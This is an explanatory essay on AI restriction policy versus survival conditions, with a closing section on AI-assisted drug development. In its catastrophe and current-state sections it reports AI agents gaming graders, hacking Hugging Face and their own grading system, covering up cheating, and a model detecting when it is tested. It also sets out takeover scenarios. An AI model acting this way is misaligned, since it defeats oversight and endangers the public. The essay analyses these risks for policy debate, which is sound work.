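# Restricting Advanced AI and Keeping It Compatible with Human Survival

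## Background: the promise, the danger and the kinds of restriction

Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or beyond the level of today's strongest models. It may help researchers cure diseases that are now fatal, so patients with those diseases have good reason to want it soon. Many of the people who build it think it could also kill everyone. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether to hold back its development, and about how much weight to give the expected cures and other benefits when deciding.

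Some writers argue from their own lives. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still asks for slower progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing at 58 in *full speed ahead*, wonders about his odds of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The analogy is limited, because a surgical patient can consent to the risk and nobody else dies if the operation fails.

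### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or reading medical scans. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals people intend.

In this debate, existential risk means human extinction or any permanent loss of human control over the future. The catastrophe probability is the chance that building or running an AI system causes either one. Some estimates cover only extinction. They are hard to compare with the others because people could in principle lose control to machines and still survive.

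A restriction is any rule or agreement that limits how fast or how far AI capabilities may advance. Proposals take four main forms:

- A halt stops capability development with no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay.
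- A pause is a temporary stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked in 2023 for six months without giant AI experiments.
- Pacing slows capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants companies to take the time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so.
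- A conditional ban prohibits development and lapses once developers satisfy stated conditions on safety or public consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) backs a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and continue until both conditions hold.

A law can limit new AI capabilities without restricting existing systems. In a podcast episode on slowing AI down, Rodriguez (2026) points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today.

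### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

The argument starts with how companies train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. An agent can earn a high score by doing the task honestly or by fooling the grader. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures on the problem in November 2026. Developers penalise cheating when they catch it, but Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

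An agent trained this way may acquire goals that correlate with reward but that nobody intended. According to Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), such goals could motivate the agent to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide the evidence.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, according to Amodei, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The economic damage was small. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, he thinks, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

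AI companies want to automate their own research. If they succeed, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, which speeds up the next improvement, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Christiano thinks that six months of fully automated research might bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects superintelligence to follow. A misaligned system at that level could resist correction, and anyone who tried to stop it would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover by such a system or soon after.

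The evidence for the early part of this argument is public and fairly strong. AI agents do cheat to get higher scores, and they sometimes break into systems to do it. The claim that a more capable agent would go on to disempower people is an extrapolation, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept it.

### Why others think it unlikely

In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the argument's picture of intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. On this view, no amount of thinking would give a machine a reliable plan for defeating humanity. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent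 than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually pass us. This is a good answer to doubts about whether AI can surpass people, but a weaker one to the point about experiments, which bears on how quickly a very intelligent system could use its intelligence to gain power.

Pinker also thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to a summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*. A machine can solve problems very well without wanting anything for itself. But Christiano's argument does not depend on an inborn drive, because control over people and computers helps a machine score well on almost any measure. Pinker does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

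Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* offers a more modest reading of the Hugging Face episode. It accepts that the agents broke instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, and have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They argue that new risks usually look a lot like old ones. In their view, powerful software can do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals, and the remedies are less sweeping than either camp supposes.

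The newsletter AI as Normal Technology takes a similar view and expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its article *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* calls warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. The article describes AI as an amplifier of dangers that societies already neglect, such as pandemics and cascading failures of computer networks. It does say that Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents might take over the internet deserves study.

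Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI is more likely to help against other threats to humanity, such as engineered viruses and asteroid strikes, than to become a threat itself. A system that could design a virus could also design the vaccine, so a ban might block tools people need. This is a real drawback of restriction, but it has little bearing on loss of control, since an AI could be excellent at designing vaccines and still be impossible to correct.

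Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate about AI's dangers and that journalists defer to its insiders. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers that experts with no company ties worry just as much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The concern among independent experts rebuts the charge that the warnings are marketing, though these experts can be mistaken too.

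### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems now complete a lot of work that takes a skilled person a day or more. On a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each, systems did under 2% acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. Christiano cited the latter figure in Toronto, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also judged that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade, as BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use. It also detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, Rodriguez says, so its good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of how it behaves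 elsewhere.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This measures effort and does not mean that research runs four times as fast. Over two months in the autumn, Christiano raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI research from one half to about two thirds, based on data he considers weak.

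Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set in a 2023 survey of researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 1,321 of these researchers with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

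The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a different event, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Its panel gave one forecast for a scenario where AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a scenario where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Events since the survey closed in June fit the second scenario better.

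In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, the figure that drew the most public attention (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low (Outlook India, *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

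| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
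| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | CBS News |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies build as fast as they can | None given | About 50% | Christiano and Wiblin |
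| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | AI kills everyone | None given | About 80% | Astral Codex Ten |

By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he is not worried. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that figure in arguing for a worldwide restriction.

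None of these numbers comes from a tested model. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls them guesswork with a percentage attached, and Christiano largely agrees, saying any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Talking Points Memo quotes Marcus, an AI critic who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible account of the companies. Given this spread, an argument for or against restriction is weak if it holds only at one particular probability.

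### The dispute since 2003

In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk, provided that future generations count. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, though Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In October 2025 a public statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum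 speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

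## How the two goals differ

A restriction succeeds if its limit on AI capabilities holds. A survival condition requires developers, however fast they work, to keep the probability of catastrophe below a level that people accept, and it succeeds if people stay alive and in control of their future. People could achieve either goal without the other, but the two are easy to mistake for one demand because many campaigners want both.

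A restriction requires the capability of the strongest AI system to stay within a limit that lawmakers set and may raise over time. A survival condition requires the probability of catastrophe under a plan for developing AI to stay within the highest level that people will accept. Capability affects that probability, but so do other things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

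### Four combinations

Development could be fast and compatible with survival. Suppose alignment turns out to be fairly easy, AI systems do most of the alignment research, and outside testers confirm the results. Companies could then release a much stronger model every few months while p stayed tiny. Amodei doubts that safety work can keep up at the present speed, but the definitions allow this case.

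Fast development could also be incompatible with survival, and most of the warnings are about this risk. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. People could recover from that, but they might not if companies kept automating their research without fixing the misalignment and a much stronger swarm later tried the same thing.

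Amodei's plan aims for AI development that is both slower and compatible with human survival. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend that time on alignment.

A restriction could hold perfectly and still end in catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that governments forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed number of operations, and everybody obeys. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the best model under the cap gets stronger every year, until one is strong enough to seize control. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, regards algorithms as a serious obstacle to restraint. Computing power comes from a specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to enforce limits. Algorithmic research is much harder to monitor, and each advance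 lets developers do more with any computing power that escapes the rules.

Or suppose governments ban superintelligence for 15 years, nobody works on alignment during the ban, and companies then build it with the methods they would have used at the start. Everyone gets 15 more years, which is very valuable, but then the same catastrophe happens.

Neither goal implies the other. In practice they often go together, because safety research takes time, and Carlsmith points out that this is true even if AI systems do most of it. But anyone who backs a restriction for the sake of survival needs to explain what people will do with the time it gains.

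### Success, evidence and endings

Inspectors can tell whether a restriction is working by counting chips, visiting data centres and checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. A survival condition is much harder to check, because nobody can observe a probability and people can learn little from a good outcome about how much danger they were in. If a project carried a 20% risk of human extinction, humanity would still have an 80% chance of surviving, and the survivors might well conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

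The goals also permit different things. Under a cap on computing power alone, a company may build any model below the cap, even one that could help someone design a virus to kill most of the world's people. Under a survival condition, it may build a model of any size, but only if the model is safe enough.

Suppose researchers found a method that reliably made superintelligence safe, and independent teams confirmed it. A survival condition would let developers use the method immediately. A fixed-term ban would still last until its end date, and a permanent ban would last until a legislature repealed it. If instead a modest model broke out of its test environment and resisted correction, a survival condition would require tighter rules at once, while a restriction would impose nothing further if the model was under its limit.

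A restriction on advanced AI can end on a set date, by a vote or when developers meet some condition, but the need to keep AI compatible with human survival never really ends, because the next model may be dangerous even if the last one was safe.

The two goals lead to the same policy when every known way of building superintelligence carries a risk above c. In that case, the only plan that satisfies the survival condition is not to build it, so anyone who holds that condition has to support a ban for now. Someone who wants AI stopped mainly to protect jobs could vote for the same law. These two people would disagree once a safe method appeared. They would already disagree about weaker systems, because a program that reads medical scans can threaten a radiologist's job without threatening humanity.

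### Restraint as one means among several

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names three factors in developing advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it. In the notation above, safety progress lowers p at a given level of capability, risk evaluation gives people an estimate of p, and capability restraint stops them from going ahead while p exceeds c.

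Restricting AI is not enough to ensure survival, because without safety progress the restriction would have to last forever, and without risk evaluation nobody would know when to tighten or lift it. Safety research and good forecasts are also insufficient on their own. A company could learn that its next model would probably be uncontrollable and train it anyway because a rival was about to do the same. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often fail to face this. In his view, if they admit that survival would require a serious slowdown in some realistic scenarios and still reject one, they are accepting death in those scenarios.

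Carlsmith concludes that people should at least develop the ability to slow AI development, in case the evidence gets worse. The argument is stronger for having this ability than for using it, because using it is riskier. He worries that restraint could do more harm than good in several ways. International restrictions tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development. A badly designed slowdown could give authoritarian governments an advantage, provoke a political backlash, or let unused advances accumulate until they all reach an unprepared society at once.

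Carlsmith also distinguishes red-lighting, which halts further progress, from green-lighting, which approves the next step once it is safe enough. A survival condition needs both, but green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries because an international body that evaluates new systems may need access to algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret. Negotiators may therefore find it easier to agree on a halt than on a rule that allows safe projects, even if every government involved would prefer the rule.

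An approach older than the 2023 pause letter treats survival as a design problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig ended the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook with a section on what happens if the field succeeds, but they reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he told a London audience that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he tries to explain how to make sure it is not the last.

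Russell argues that the problem lies in giving machines fixed objectives. A very capable machine will pursue a badly chosen objective relentlessly, and it will have a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, since it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

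Keeping advanced AI compatible with human survival doesn't require a particular pace. If engineers could build compatible machines next year, they could go ahead, and if it took them 50 years, they would have to wait. Russell also wants more than survival. He describes the problem of control as keeping absolute power over machines more powerful than people, and he wants those machines to remain beneficial forever. But a design helps only if companies adopt it, and a company in a race may prefer whatever works soonest. So even a good technical solution might need a restriction to give companies time to use it.

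### How the benefits come in

Under a strict survival condition, developers first discard every plan with p above c, however large its benefits. They then pick the most beneficial plan that remains.

Suppose three plans would each bring cures for most major diseases. A race would take 8 years and carry an 8% risk of catastrophe. A paced plan would take 12 years and carry a 1% risk. A very slow plan would take 30 years and carry a 0.8% risk. If c, the highest acceptable risk, is 1%, the race is ruled out, however many diseases it would cure. The other two plans are acceptable, and the paced plan is better because patients get the cures 18 years sooner.

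No plan can eliminate the risk entirely. Amodei writes that people can never reduce the risks to precisely zero, though he believes that the right choices can make them very small. Even a worldwide ban leaves some chance that somebody breaks it. People therefore have to choose a threshold above zero, which involves weighing the benefits against the risk. Suppose somebody proposes to lower the threshold c from 1% to 0.9%. The paced plan would then fail, and patients would wait 18 more years in exchange for a risk that is 0.2 percentage points lower. Anyone who judges whether the lower risk justifies the wait is weighing the benefits against the risk.

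Economists would call the exchange rate a shadow price. Let B(c) be the greatest benefit available when the threshold is c. The slope of B at the chosen threshold is the rate at which people give up benefit to reduce risk slightly further. Whoever sets c accepts some exchange rate, even if they never calculate it.

A constraint is still useful even if people set it by weighing benefits against risks. A town weighs convenience against deaths when it sets a speed limit, but a driver who is late for work still has to obey it. A risk threshold that people choose in advance could bind AI companies in the same way, so that a company could not exceed it just because it had a promising drug programme. Under a pure trade-off, a large enough promised benefit can justify any risk, which gives companies a reason to promise large benefits.

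The threshold also needs a time period, because a 1% risk repeated every year, rather than taken once, comes to almost 40% over 50 years.

### What the proposals ask for

Campaigners, executives and legislators have combined the two goals in different ways. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's main demand was a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted every major developer to take part, outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on a pause quickly.

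The October 2025 statement, which Hinton and Bengio backed, set two conditions instead of a length of time. Most scientists would have to agree that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to be firmly in favour. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes both the statement and the 2023 letter.

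The requirement for scientific consensus is roughly a survival condition without a numerical threshold, while the requirement for public buy-in concerns consent. If every scientist agreed that a system was safe but the public still did not want it, the prohibition would stay. There is a decent case for this, since everyone would bear the risk and live with the result, but it could block a system that is compatible with human survival.

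The Future of Life Institute sets similar conditions but adds a minimum wait of 15 years. If researchers solved alignment in year three, a survival condition would let companies build then, while the institute would have them wait another 12 years. A fixed minimum is useful because nobody can shorten it by declaring alignment solved too early. The institute also asks for "provable" guarantees, a stricter standard than scientific consensus. Separately, it supports a pause on training new frontier models until adequate oversight exists.

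Yudkowsky and Soares propose an open-ended treaty to halt advanced AI development, one of the most severe restrictions on offer, as a means to human survival. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes for both of them that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. He spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, before he recognised that alignment does not happen automatically. He now calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to do the job properly.

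Yudkowsky treats doubt that a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone as an ordinary disagreement, but he calls it madness to accept that it probably would and build it anyway. This suggests that he and Amodei disagree mostly about how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. The ban has no condition for lifting it, and Landes (2026) notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to do so. Superintelligence would stay illegal even if researchers solved alignment completely, which makes this part of the bill a halt and stricter than the October 2025 statement. Not all of the bill's supporters argue for permanence. In the Los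 Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, says a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, regardless of what researchers had learned about alignment by then. The rules would address safety by requiring companies to obtain a charter, submit plans before development, and get approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’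 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which might have covered some models already in use. The bill they introduced, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The part about disempowerment concerns what a system could do, regardless of how likely the system is to do it, even though it sounds like a survival condition. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would still be capable of disempowering people, so the bill would ban it.

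The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which may make it much broader than its title suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists six such traits, any one of which is enough for a ban. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, even inside a company. Other traits include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

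The sponsors said in September that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the strongest systems people use now. That goes well beyond limiting new capabilities, and it fits poorly with Casar's assurance about medicine. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would last until people have better control of the situation. That bill would be closer to a conditional ban.

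In his essays, Amodei puts survival first and treats controlling the pace of AI development as a way to protect it. In September he said that progress would still seem fast under his plan, and proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then global coordination. In November he added principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams (2026), companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

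Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which is what a survival condition requires. His appeal to benefits fits that condition less well. The benefits are a good reason to prefer a paced plan to a pause if the plan is already safe enough, but if it isn't, a strict condition would rule out the plan whatever its benefits.

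| Proposal | What it limits | What would end the limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Conditional ban |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | At least 15 years, safety guarantees and global consent | Conditional ban with a minimum term |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | No date; they hope people will eventually build it safely | Halt for the sake of survival |
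| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | A new act of Congress | Halt |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development above 10^25 training operations | A staffed department with clear rules | Pause, then licensing |
| Amodei | The rate of capability gains | Each further advance depends on safety thresholds | Pacing for the sake of survival |

### A halt by another name?

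A sceptic may suspect that requiring AI to be "compatible with survival" amounts to halting it. Nobody knows how to prove that a system far more intelligent than its makers is safe, so a rule that demands proof would ban such systems indefinitely, even if it appeared to allow them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lend this view some support. In an essay described by Common Dreams, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become.

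But Westover and Sheffield reach the opposite conclusion from the sceptic. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that Amodei's plan would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

Both suspicions are reasonable, and which one comes true depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether p is below c, development halts if developers must show that it is, but continues at full speed if the government must show that p is above c. Anthropic seems to take different positions on this in its essays and its lobbying. According to Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, the only federal bill that the company's lobbyists have promoted would let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

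One fairly simple way to test whether a supporter of the survival condition really wants a halt is to ask what evidence would change their mind. Someone who can describe a result that would satisfy them, and who wants to fund the research that might produce it, holds a different position from someone who cannot, though in late 2026 both may still vote for the same ban on superintelligence. The sceptic is right that the condition could amount to a long halt for the most powerful systems.

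### Survival without freedom

The survival condition rules out futures in which people survive as the pets or prisoners of a machine, because the catastrophe probability includes permanent loss of control. Such futures are the basis for another complaint, that survival is too low a standard.

The condition also leaves open which humans are in control. If a small group used a perfectly obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever, humanity would be alive and some humans would be in charge. That would literally meet the condition, although almost everyone would have lost their freedom. The Future of Life Institute opposes this kind of concentrated power as well as loss of control to machines. Restrictions can make this problem worse. For example, allowing only one approved project to build the strongest systems might lower the risk of a machine takeover but raise the risk of a human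 one. This is the side effect that most concerns Carlsmith.

People might also give up control gradually. The institute expects that superintelligent systems would, even at best, disempower huge numbers of people, who would hand over their labour, planning and much of their decision-making to machines. This would count as a catastrophe only if people could not take those decisions back, because they would then have lost control permanently, even though no machine had seized it.

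Survival is too weak as a description of a good future, but it may still be the right minimum requirement for AI. People disagree much more about freedom, equality and the value of work than about extinction, and a requirement that included all of these would be harder to agree on and to test. Democracies can require more of AI later, but only if it leaves people alive and able to correct it.

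## How AI improves medicine and what limits the speed

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine. How much patients would lose from a restriction depends on which parts of medicine AI speeds up. It can help researchers invent treatments, and it can help clinicians diagnose people and use existing treatments. New drugs take longer to reach patients than improvements in diagnosis and care, mainly because researchers have to test the drugs in people and wait for the results.

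### From an idea to a patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group of people to check that it is safe and see how the body handles it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients. Phase 3 is a larger trial that has to confirm the benefit. If it does, the company applies to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. After approval, somebody still has to manufacture the drug, pay for it and get it to patients.

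Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years from target to approval, and the clinical part takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Cancer drug trials take longer, 10.8 years on average, and fewer than 5% of the drugs get through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

Most drugs of every kind fail in human trials. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives success rates of 52% in phase 1, 28.9% in phase 2 and 8.1% from the start of trials to approval. About 15 of every 100 drugs that enter trials therefore get through phase 2.

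| Step | Time or success rate | What more capable AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Three to six years, including laboratory tests | Speeds it up a lot |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Included above | Can predict some results, but cells and animals still need time to respond |
| Phase 1 | 52% pass | Better molecules may fail less often, but the trial takes about as long |
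| Phase 2 | 28.9% of the remainder pass | No clear effect so far |
| Phase 3 and approval | About 54% of the remainder succeed | Could allow smaller trials if drugs work much better |
| Manufacture and delivery | Varies by drug and country | Little direct effect |

### Drugs that AI helped to design

Rentosertib's development shows how fast AI can be and which steps take the most time. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a paper by Insilico's researchers, reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a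 molecule ready for formal safety testing. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the drug's development, says Insilico now averages 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate and puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years.

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test of benefit, in 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air each could force out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest single dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, ranging from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 on the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo.

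Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if things go well. By then the drug will have spent more than six years in patient trials and review, counting from the start of phase 2a enrolment in June 2023. That is about four times as long as its design took. About half of the people diagnosed when phase 3 began will have died by the time the drug is approved. A better AI model would do little for them, because the drug already exists and the researchers are waiting for evidence.

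Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, but that depends on what counts as one. In December 2025, Generate:Biomedicines started a phase 3 trial of an asthma antibody it had engineered with AI, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also cites the latest broad count, from a 2026 cancer conference. Of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 phase 2. By the end of July 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval.

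The best-known success rates come from an older and smaller group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had succeeded in phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs historically. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the usual rate in most accounts. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule itself, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. But AI has not yet made researchers much better at predicting whether acting on a target will help patients, which is what phase 2 tests.

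Even the phase 1 result may overstate AI's contribution. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* includes an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The phase 2 comparison is also uncertain, because published estimates of the normal success rate range from about 29% to 40%. If the lower estimate is right, AI-designed drugs may already be doing somewhat better than others, but the sample is too small to tell.

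Many attempts to design drugs with software have failed. DSP-1181, generally considered the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did so in 2020, but its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped a phase 1 trial in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

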